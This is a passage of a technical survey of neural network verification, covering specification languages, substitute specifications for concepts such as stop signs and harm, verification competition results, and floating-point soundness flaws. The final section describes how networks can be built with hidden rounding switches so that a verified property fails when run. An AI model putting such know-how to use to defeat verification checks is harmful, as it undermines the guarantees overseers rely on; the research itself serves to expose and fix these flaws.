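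These extra layers can make verification much harder. Alberti and colleagues ran the ten ACAS Xu properties on one network each, in both rescaled and original units. PyRAT settled six properties in rescaled units but only two in original units, and ran out of time on the rest. The verifier nnenum settled all ten in rescaled units, but in original units it crashed on three and gave the same answers for the other seven. In original units, the Python interface to Marabou reported counterexamples to four true properties. Alberti and colleagues explain that their translation breaks the inputs into single numbers, while verifiers are fastest on large tensors. Vehicle rewrites the property instead of the network, so it needs no extra layers to convert units.

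### Verification as a programming-language problem

In a 2025 paper, Cordeiro and colleagues argue that neural network verification is a programming-language challenge. They say researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected five other needs: precise semantics, support for the embedding gap, agreement between the verified network and the running program, proof certificates, and a link between specifications and training. None of the tools they compared met all five needs, and in their assessment α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, met none.

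Their ideal is one language for training, specification and proof, in which types express the required properties. They admit this language would not remove the embedding gap, because someone would still have to prove that the conversions between real quantities and network inputs are correct. They also expect few people to give up their current tools. For the near future, they suggest keeping those tools but giving each a formal description of its inputs, outputs and guarantees.

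The thesis explains well why so many properties went unstated, but a better language does not make them easier to prove. Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to state in nine lines that two five-input networks never differ by more than 0.125 in their first output. Every verifier they tried ran out of time trying to prove this.

Closing the language gap has so far required careful design but little new mathematics. Type systems and formal semantics are standard tools of programming-language research, and software verifiers had long compared two runs of a program by making two copies of it. Vehicle's compiler eliminates variables using Gaussian elimination and Fourier-Motzkin elimination, both established methods. Writing the missing definition of ONNX also calls for patient engineering, since the operations it would describe are well understood.

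### What the languages still cannot express

VNN-LIB 2.0 allows products of variables but not sines or cosines, so the power-grid benchmark still needs its workaround. Specifications also cannot refer to a network's derivatives, which would help in stating how quickly the network's output may change as its input changes. Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add derivatives.

A query can only test whether suitable inputs exist, so it cannot express the nested condition for a backdoor, which is that one trigger works on every picture in some infinite set. For a list of 100 pictures, a user can declare 100 copies of the network and require the same trigger in each. CAISAR does not directly support such nested conditions either.

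A query can similarly cover only a fixed number of steps in a sequence of actions. Ten copies of a controller can represent ten steps if simple arithmetic describes how the surroundings respond. An unlimited number of steps needs an argument outside the language, such as the Agda proof about the car. A query also cannot cover texts of every length, because every tensor has a fixed shape. Researchers have built separate tools for systems whose motion follows differential equations, and these tools have their own competition.

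VNN-LIB has no way to state that a network is correct on 99.9% of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues consider a language for such probabilistic properties desirable and mention only early work towards one. Adding a symbol for probability would be easy, but whoever writes the specification would also have to define how likely each input is, and nobody has a formula for that when the inputs are photographs of streets.

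Links to data sets raise the same difficulty. CAISAR and Vehicle can read a file of images and apply a property to each one, whereas in VNN-LIB someone has to write every image into the specification. A data set is usually a substitute for the full set of inputs that the network will receive in use, which the specification should cover. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases no precise mathematical definition of that set exists. Specification writers therefore use small regions around known examples, and the proof does not extend to a street scene outside those regions.

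## Experiments in specifying what has no definition: images, language and harm

A self-driving car should slow down when its camera shows a stop sign. To write this rule as a condition on pixels, someone would have to describe every image of a stop sign, from any distance and angle, in any light, even with a branch in front of it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use this example and conclude, as Bollig did about dogs, that such a description would make the network unnecessary. The same difficulty arises with pedestrians, requests for medical advice and harm.

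Researchers have therefore tested substitute conditions that a verifier can handle and that roughly match the undefined concept. A proof then holds for the substitute, and its value depends on how well the substitute matches the concept.

### Balls around training images

Local robustness is the most common substitute for a definition. For handwritten digits, it requires only images that people have labelled and the assumption that small changes to the pixels leave the digit unchanged. The images within a distance ε of a labelled image form a ball around it. If the balls on which a network has been verified covered most of the images it will receive, together they could replace a definition.

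*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) reports that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, such balls cover none of the test images. One test image of a 1 is 0.53 from the nearest training image, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changing that training image by 0.2 per pixel made the network classify it as an 8. Any ball around the training image that a verifier can prove safe therefore reaches less than halfway to the test image.

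A better network would not solve this problem. Every pixel of every image is within 0.5 of medium grey, so a ball of radius 0.5 around any digit contains the same plain grey image, and no classifier can label that image as both a 1 and a 7. The distance also does not match what people see. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but it turns some black pixels white, which counts as a change of almost 1.

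### Patterns of active units

Geng and colleagues instead describe a digit by the units that it activates inside the network. For each unit, they calculate the share of a digit's training images that switch it on. If the share is at least δ, the pattern requires the unit to be on, and if it is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires it to be off. The pattern ignores all other units. Lowering δ adds units to the pattern, so fewer images match it. For the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images, the numbers were:

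| δ | Test images of 1 that match | Test images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that matches the pattern as a 1, however far the input is from any training image. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1. The paper's abstract gives this figure for MNIST as a whole, but the proof is only for the digit 1. With δ = 1, the pattern covers 99%, but the proof fails. Even for matching inputs within 0.2 of one training image, Marabou found counterexamples for four of the nine wrong digits and ran out of time on three. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few units as possible, because these cover more unseen images.

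The weakness of this method is that the pattern comes from the network under test. The proof shows that the network classifies all matching inputs as 1, but not that they look like a 1, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some may be meaningless images. If the training data contained many plain sevens mislabelled as ones, the network would learn to classify such sevens as ones. They could then match the pattern, and the proof could still succeed.

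*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this circularity by deriving specifications from reference algorithms, which are conventional programs for the same task. Experts can check these specifications, which still apply after the network is retrained. The ACAS Xu table served as a similar reference. This approach works for controlling traffic on computer networks, but no conventional program recognizes pedestrians well enough to act as a reference.

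### A second network inside the specification

Xie and colleagues use a second network in place of the missing definition. If f controls the car and g detects stop signs, the rule becomes "if g(x) is yes, then f(x) is decelerate". The verifier represents both networks as constraints on the same input x and searches for an image that breaks the rule.

They tested three kinds of property on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs reduced to 256 inputs, using networks with at most three hidden layers of 35 units:

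- if the reference network detects a certain class, the main network outputs that class;
- the main network is confident in its answer on inputs that resemble the training data;
- two networks with different designs give nearly the same outputs.

For the digits, the verifier found counterexamples to all three properties, apart from one timeout. For every traffic-sign network, it proved the first property and refuted the other two. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties, and they suspect that the first held for the traffic signs because of the low resolution.

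Such a proof shows only that two networks agree. The rule still holds if both miss a sign covered in snow, or if g never detects anything. Xie and colleagues recommend training the networks on different data, preferably with different designs, to make shared mistakes less likely.

Mistakes by the reference network can also make a proof fail. The verifier searches all possible images, including random noise that no camera would record. If g takes one such image for a stop sign and f does not, the rule is false. The second property therefore includes an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on digits tends to reconstruct other images badly, so the property covers only inputs with a small reconstruction error. Xie and colleagues found counterexamples that looked like digits only after they added this restriction. It helps engineers find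 faults, but nobody has proved that the autoencoder accepts all realistic images and no others. appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* notes that defining, training and verifying the reference networks is also a challenge.

### Generated images of a runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verifies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. The original colour images were 200 by 360 pixels, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), but the controller receives them reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The safety requirement concerns only the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The specification lacks a link between these quantities and the 128 pixels.

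To provide this link, Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the position, the heading, and two extra numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Since the generator's output is the controller's input, the two form a single network with four inputs. Most verifiers cannot handle the kind of generator that produces the best images, so they trained a plain ReLU network to imitate one.

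They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angle over all the images that the generator can produce there. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this step, they proved that an aircraft with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. They also proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway, within 10 degrees of the right heading, reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards.

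Unlike proofs about balls around single images, this proof covers the whole journey, but only for images that the generator can produce. The training images all came from the same 200 metres of a simulated runway. After the first verification runs, Katz, Corso and colleagues noticed that the generator often produced strange images when the two extra numbers were close to −1 or 1. They therefore restricted these numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, so the specification no longer covers those images.

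To check the generator's coverage, they used the verification tool to find the generated image closest to each training image, for the same position and heading. In the worst case for the generator they chose, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. However, the proof doesn't necessarily cover a real image that is close to a generated one. The measurement also used only training images, so it may overestimate how well the generator covers new ones.

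### Generated fog and rotation

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, applied generators to changes such as fog, for which nobody has a simple formula. Their generator takes an image and a short vector z, and returns a changed image. The specification requires the classifier to give the right class for every z within a distance δ of zero. For each kind of change, they took 100 correctly classified images and counted how many the verifier could prove safe within 20 minutes each.

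| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits | Shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Small photographs | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Small photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These results are hard to relate to real conditions because δ has no physical unit. Its effect depends on the image and the generator, so nobody can translate δ = 0.2 into degrees of rotation or metres of visibility. The training examples also came from a program that adds artificial fog or blur to ordinary images. The counts omit any safe images on which the verifier ran out of time.

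In another experiment, two training methods produced digit classifiers with similar accuracy on generated slanted images, 78.7% and 79.5%. At δ = 0.1, the verifier proved 37.0% of the tested images safe for the first classifier and 73.8% for the second. Testing average accuracy would not have revealed this difference. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the later use of the slanted digits as a competition benchmark.

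### Concepts and sentences as vectors

A vision-language model such as CLIP converts images and captions into vectors, and is trained so that the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use these vectors to write specifications in ordinary words. They average the vectors of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction for the concept "metallic". They measure the concept's strength in an image by the cosine of the angle between this direction and the image's vector. A specification can then require that whenever a classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger in the image than "ears".

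Mangal and colleagues used a ResNet18 classifier, which turns each image into a vector of 512 numbers and calculates the class from that vector with a final linear layer. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from these vectors to CLIP's. The map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. They took 522 comparisons between concepts from human annotations and tried to verify those that held on more than 95% of the training images. Checking each comparison took at most a few seconds because the calculation involves only the map and the final layer.

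The verifier is this fast because it ignores almost the entire network. It checks a box of vectors that Mangal and colleagues built from known images, and nothing guarantees that a new image will produce a vector inside the box. They also state that the proof is sound only relative to their interpretation of the concepts. In one case, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP, which was meant to judge the classifier, recognized the plane, but the classifier's vector still counted as a ship after the map converted it into CLIP's terms.

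Researchers have used similar regions for language. For example, a chatbot may have to recognize when a user asks whether it is human, however the user phrases the question. *NLP Verification* (2024) converts a sentence and several rewordings into vectors and encloses them in a geometric shape. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every vector in the shape. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's safeNLP benchmark has 30 inputs and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The proof does not cover the much larger network that converts sentences into vectors.

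Such a shape can include sentences with a different meaning or leave out valid rewordings. Suppose each sentence has only two coordinates, and two rewordings are at (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3). The smallest box around them also contains (0.6, 0.7), where a sentence with a different meaning may lie. A third rewording may lie outside the box, at (0.7, 0.5). *NLP Verification* measures the second kind of error by generating more rewordings automatically and checking whether they fall inside the verified regions. This embedding gap is harder to close than the one between metres and rescaled numbers, because no formula determines which vectors correspond to which meanings.

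### Harm as a comparison between outcomes

Unlike stop signs, harm has formal definitions. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default action, or zero if they would have been no better off.

Suppose half of all untreated patients survive a disease. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Drug B cures 80% and kills 20%, so its survival rate is the same, but it kills some patients who would have lived without it. If drug B is equally likely to kill patients who would have survived untreated and patients who would not, these patients are 10% of the total. This figure cannot be calculated from survival statistics alone, because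 no patient is both treated and untreated. Calculating it requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each event depends on others.

The definition gives a disputed result when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a faulty pump gives a patient a fatal overdose, and a second faulty pump would have done the same at that moment if the first had not. The patient would have died either way, so simply comparing outcomes gives zero harm, although most people would say the first pump harmed the patient. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a theory of actual causation, which allows one to hold fixed the fact that the second pump delivered nothing. The patient would then have survived without the first overdose, so the first pump caused the death.

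Their definition also requires the outcome to be worse than a default level of well-being, which someone has to choose. A doctor who withholds an experimental drug may harm the patient if the default is recovery, but not if it is continued illness. The definitions make such disagreements precise, but a verifier would still need the causal model, the value of each outcome and the default. For a chatbot, the causal model would have to predict how people react to what they read.

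Recent work on AI agents mostly restricts particular actions instead of defining harm. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for rules that a separate program checks while an agent runs. A rule might require the user's permission before the agent deletes a file. This rule has a clear meaning because the program can recognize a deletion. A rule against messages that harm their reader would again need a learned classifier. The checks limit what the network can do but prove nothing about the network itself.

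### Approximate specifications with a known error

All of these methods except the reference algorithms move the problem into another unverified object, such as a detector, a generator, a map between vectors or a causal model. This can still be progress if someone can measure how far that object is from the real concept and account for that error in the proof.

A specification can miss real inputs or require the wrong output. *AutoSpec* (2024) counts both kinds of error on labelled data. Suppose a set of specifications covers 900 of 1,000 examples, and the correct output meets the requirements in 880 of those 900. The specifications then miss 100 examples and are wrong about 20. Both counts matter, since a specification that allows every output is never wrong, but proving that a network meets it is useless.

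A proof about generated images can account for the generator's error. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − η, a real runway image is within a distance β of some image generated for the same position and heading. If a verifier proves that the controller steers safely on every image within β of a generated one, then the controller also steers safely on a real image with probability at least 1 − η. This argument needs no new mathematics, but verification becomes harder because allowing an error of β lets all 128 pixels vary, which raises the effective input dimension from 4 to 132.

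Wu and colleagues cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter that gives such a β, with high probability, for one type of generator if the generator's average training loss over all possible data is small enough. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relies on the same result. Wu and colleagues admit that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice, and they want people to check the generated images as well.

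One can also estimate η by testing. If 10,000 new images all lie within β of a generated one, η is below 0.03% with 95% confidence for the runway and weather in those images. If the controller receives one image per second, the probability that at least one of the 16 images in the taxiing proof lies outside the specification is then at most about 0.5%. Reducing this bound to one in a billion would take about 48 billion test images.

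A guarantee for every real image would require knowing how a camera produces images. Katz, Corso and colleagues mention earlier proofs that assume an exact geometric relation between a vehicle's position and its sensor readings, but note that complicated real scenes often have no such relation. A theory of approximate specifications could use geometry for the painted lines and a proven bound for everything else, such as rain, shadows and dirt on the lens, but nobody knows how to derive such a bound. For harm, even measuring the error is difficult, because people disagree about which verdicts are correct.

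## What the verification competitions measure

The experiments with specifications used different networks, time limits and computers, so their success rates are hard to compare. Since 2020, researchers have held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which all verifiers run on the same problems under the same limits. Its results are the broadest evidence of what verifiers can do, but they depend on who chooses the problems and how.

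### Rules and scoring

A question, or instance, consists of a network in ONNX, a specification in VNN-LIB and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon computers of equal cost. In 2026, teams could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors or one with fewer processors and a graphics processor (GPU). Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a GPU.

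A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or "unknown". A wrong answer loses the tool 150 points, which cancels 15 right ones. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In 2026 one benchmark had 12 instances and another had 1,080. If the best tool solves every instance, each one is worth 8.3 points in the first benchmark and 0.09 in the second.

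The competing teams also vote on the benchmarks, which enter the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for them and the extended track if they get at least one vote. Teams have little reason to vote for a benchmark that their tool cannot read, so the regular track probably favours networks that most tools already support. According to Ladner and colleagues, the developers of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026.

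Tools earn points for a correct verdict, whether or not they have a proof. SobolBox runs the network on well-spread sample inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "unsat" if the outputs it has found rule out a violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, since a violation may lie between the samples. SobolBox still got credit for 204 of them.

### The results of 2026

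The regular track had 3,373 instances. The table lists the four best tools and SuperSimple, which its developer kept simple to provide a baseline.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
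| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If this fails, it computes linear bounds and tightens them by adjusting their slopes, but it never splits the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the winner's lead comes from proofs. Splitting can't account for all of that lead, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and several benchmarks exclude instances that simple linear bounds can prove.

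α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound, as the best tools have done for years. Its name refers to two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds. Each α is the slope of the lower line under a ReLU, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Take ReLU(z) − z/2 for z between −1 and 1, whose true minimum is 0. With a slope of 0 or 1, the lower bound is −0.5. With a slope of 0.5, the line z/2 cancels the second term and the bound is exactly 0. The tool searches for good slopes in all units at once by gradient ascent, the method that also trains networks.

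The β values account for splits. Suppose the tool examines the case in which a unit is on, so z ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) = z. If it ignored this condition, its lower bound on z would still be −1. But when z ≥ 0, subtracting βz for any β ≥ 0 never raises the result, so a lower bound on z − βz is also a lower bound on z. With β = 1, that bound is 0, the true minimum in this case. Shortening the interval would give the same answer here, but in a real network z depends on many inputs, and the condition z ≥ 0 constrains their combined values rather than each input's range separately. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that with β values the verifier doesn't have to solve a linear program for every case, so a GPU can bound thousands of cases together.

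### A verifier written with a coding agent

Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University say they built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software made by instructing an AI model instead of writing the code by hand.

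They say Vibecheck combines existing techniques, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, exact methods for small problems and several kinds of relaxation. They call only its GPU-based branch and bound "maybe new". The project also had expert guidance from Bak, who had earlier written the verifier nnenum and is one of the competition's organisers.

Two people with an AI agent nearly matched a tool that a larger team had improved over many years. This is good evidence that an agent can now do much of the engineering in this field. Much of that team's research was already public, however, and reimplementing and combining known methods is different from inventing a better one.

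### Progress since 2020

The organisers score each tool against the best one of the same year, so the scores do not show how much verifiers have improved. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600 in the extended track in 2026, which means only that no tool beat it on any of the six benchmarks. The benchmarks also change from year to year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared with 24 and 6 a year later. Even a benchmark that returns may differ. For example, the one with small photographs in 100 classes had four networks in 2022 and now has two.

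The ACAS Xu properties allow the closest like-for-like comparison over a longer period. In 2017, Reluplex took about 244 hours on the checks that Katz and colleagues reported as finished. The competition's time limits for the same ten properties add up to six hours. Faster computers account for an unknown part of the difference.

NeuralSAT allows another rough comparison, because both reports list the same version of its code. It came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, behind Vibecheck and PyRAT. The ranks don't measure progress in algorithms alone, because PyRAT had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with one, and NeuralSAT lost points for answers that the organisers rejected. The developers of α,β-CROWN gave a more direct figure in 2025, when they reported that a new way of discarding solved parts of a case cut total running time by more than half on one kind of problem, proofs that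 a controller is stable. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The competition's benchmarks show that the size of the largest network a verifier can handle, which descriptions of verifiers often mention, means little without the specification.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |
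| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Generator of road images with a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |

A lattice network calculates up to 64 linear functions of two inputs, takes the minimum over each of up to 64 groups of them, and returns the largest of these minimums. Two different functions are equal along at most one line, so 64 functions produce at most 2,016 lines, one for each pair. These lines divide the plane into at most about two million regions. Within each region the order of the functions doesn't change, so the output is a single linear function. A program can therefore check every region, even though the network has 67 million parameters. Most of those parameters are zeros, which appear only because the benchmark's designer rewrote the network as ordinary layers that most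 tools can read.

The 18 specifications for VGG-16, a real image classifier, allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. If only one input value varies, the possible inputs lie on a line, and a verifier can cut the line into as many pieces as necessary. A proof for these inputs is a much weaker result than a proof for the same network when all 150,528 input values can vary.

The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller than the largest lattice networks, but all 3,072 colour values of the image can vary. Splitting each value's range in half would give 2³⁰⁷² cases. A verifier must also bound the products that attention computes, as well as the ReLUs. To make the task manageable, the benchmark's designers used only two or three layers with three attention heads each. They also replaced layer normalization, which divides by a quantity computed from the current input,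 with batch normalization, which uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore linear.

The resulting networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of the test images correctly, in a task with ten classes. The specifications allow each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. These problems are useful for developing verifiers, but the classifiers are not suitable for use in a car.

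### Networks trained to be verified

Certified training can make verification easier, as the experiments with relaxations showed. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent certified training method. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains larger ones in 200.

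| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

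In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. One after another, these checks alone would take almost 35 days and settle nothing.

Because of the timeouts, we can't tell which network in the first two rows is more robust. If all the undecided images were safe, the standard network's certified accuracy would rise to 72.62% and the wide network's to 74.61%. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower, and a faster verifier would settle the question.

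At the larger ε of 8/255, verifier speed is no longer the main problem. The standard network's certified accuracy is 21.7 points below its ordinary accuracy, and timeouts can explain at most 1.34 of those points. For most of the rest, the verifier found counterexamples, so the network is vulnerable on those inputs and only better training can help.

### Attempts on larger transformers

Large language models run on many GPUs because their weights do not fit on one, so it seems natural to divide verification the same way. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried this with two GPUs in June 2026. One of their methods stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles the full matrix only when a layer needs it. This does not change the bounds. For wide networks, it reduced peak memory on each GPU by 34% to 39% when the verifier computed bounds without splitting.

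Once the verifier starts to split the problem into cases, however, the weights account for little of the memory. It has to store a separate slope α for each unit, for each output it bounds and for each open case. In one digit classifier the weights take up about 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights between GPUs saved no memory. Raising the number of cases processed together from 512 to 4,096 increased peak memory from 212 to 1,537 megabytes. A vision transformer with 75,000 parameters, whose weights occupy 0.3 megabytes, needed about a gigabyte. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes between GPUs next, an engineering task that would not reduce the number of cases.

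Other researchers have studied actual language models but proved less about them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It bounds how strongly parts of the first layer attend to each position in the text when the input vectors change slightly. Writing out every product in an attention score would take 768², or about 590,000, terms, so the method calculates bounds directly from the formula for the score. This calculation takes about one second per sample.

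The tests on the first layer used five samples. CROWN's linear bounds had certified more than plain intervals on smaller models, but plain intervals certified more on GPT-2, so results on small transformers don't necessarily carry over to larger ones. To reach the second layer, the method describes the first by its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives. Derivatives at one point only approximate a curved function, so a sound bound has to include the approximation error.

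Limits on the attention in two of GPT-2's 12 layers are little help in predicting what the model will write. Even a proof about its next word would cover only small changes to one known text.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies a verifier to language models. It uses CORA, which represents the possible values as a zonotope, the set of points reached by adding fixed directions to a centre point, each scaled by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Zonotopes pass through linear layers without loss of precision, and they record when two values depend on the same input. The paper notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. Ladner and colleagues cite another proposal, *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, aim to develop a relaxation for large GPT models.

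Most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 and 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers.

### How the choice of questions limits the results

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular instances, but this does not mean that it could answer 94% of the questions an engineer might ask. The designers of many benchmarks filter the instances first. For the vision transformers, they removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple linear method could easily verify. For the 100-class photographs, they also removed the easy proofs but kept some instances with counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof.

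Kaulen selected his 60 instances by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. For each network he took two instances solved within ten seconds, two solved in 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original checks. Selecting instances this way makes a benchmark better for separating good tools from bad ones but worse for estimating how often verification succeeds.

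Teams can also tune their tools to the benchmarks, many of which return every year. An engineer with a new network would have to find good settings first. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning, and the organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

Most specifications cover only a small region around a known example. In one benchmark, the classifier has to keep recognizing the same object when a camera in a room moves on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or turns 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further than that between one picture and the next.

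The competition concentrates on single answers from a network, though a few benchmarks cover more. In one, tools must determine whether a safety condition for a controller holds in every state within a bounded range, but the systems have only two to six state variables and the benchmark contributes only 12 instances. Sasaki et al., who report on a separate 2026 competition for systems that a neural network controls over time, describe the two events as complementary.

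The closest benchmark to a language model is still the classifier with about 4,000 parameters that receives sentences as vectors. No benchmark requires a verifier to prove a property of a deployed language model's behavior, such as that it never reveals a password from its instructions, whatever a user writes.

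## Audits of verifiers: rounding errors, bugs and checkable proofs

In the competition, a verifier that answers "unsat" earns its points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The answer can still be wrong, because the verifier may contain a bug or its proof may hold for the network as a mathematical function but not for the program that runs.

### Three numbers, two sums

Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where adding a small number to a large one can have no effect, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 because adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1 (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*).

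Careful verifiers allow for rounding by moving every lower bound down and every upper bound up to the next number the computer can store. When such a verifier adds in the second order above, no step needs rounding, so its interval contains only 1. This is the exact sum, but a computer that adds in the first order outputs 0. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the running network can produce. They prove that interval bounds are theoretically sound but not practically sound in general, and that CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness.

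Users rarely control the order in which numbers are added. It depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can vary from run to run. A unit in an ACAS Xu network sums as many as 50 weighted inputs and a bias, and there are about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ways to add 51 numbers two at a time. A verifier could cover them all if it had the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

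### Inputs that break a proved property

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on classifiers of digits and small photographs. They took an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. Some image within the permitted distance of the darkened one was then barely on the correct side of the decision boundary. They randomly changed the pixels of this nearby image by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step until the running network misclassified it.

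They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

These networks came from ordinary robust training, but the images were chosen to be borderline. One might therefore leave a margin, for example by proving robustness for ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999. CROWN's loose bounds had a similar effect, since CROWN could not prove any of the darkened digits robust. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin gives no guarantee if an attacker can design the network. They built a network that compares a fixed score of 10⁻⁷ with a second score that is always 0 in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved it robust, but rounding errors pushed the second score above the first in all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ would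 make them look normal.

Szász and colleagues hid switches in a digit classifier. Each switch is a sum, like the one with 2⁵³, whose result depends on the precision or the order of additions. One of the possible results makes the network misclassify almost every image. On a GPU, one network classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly when it received ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

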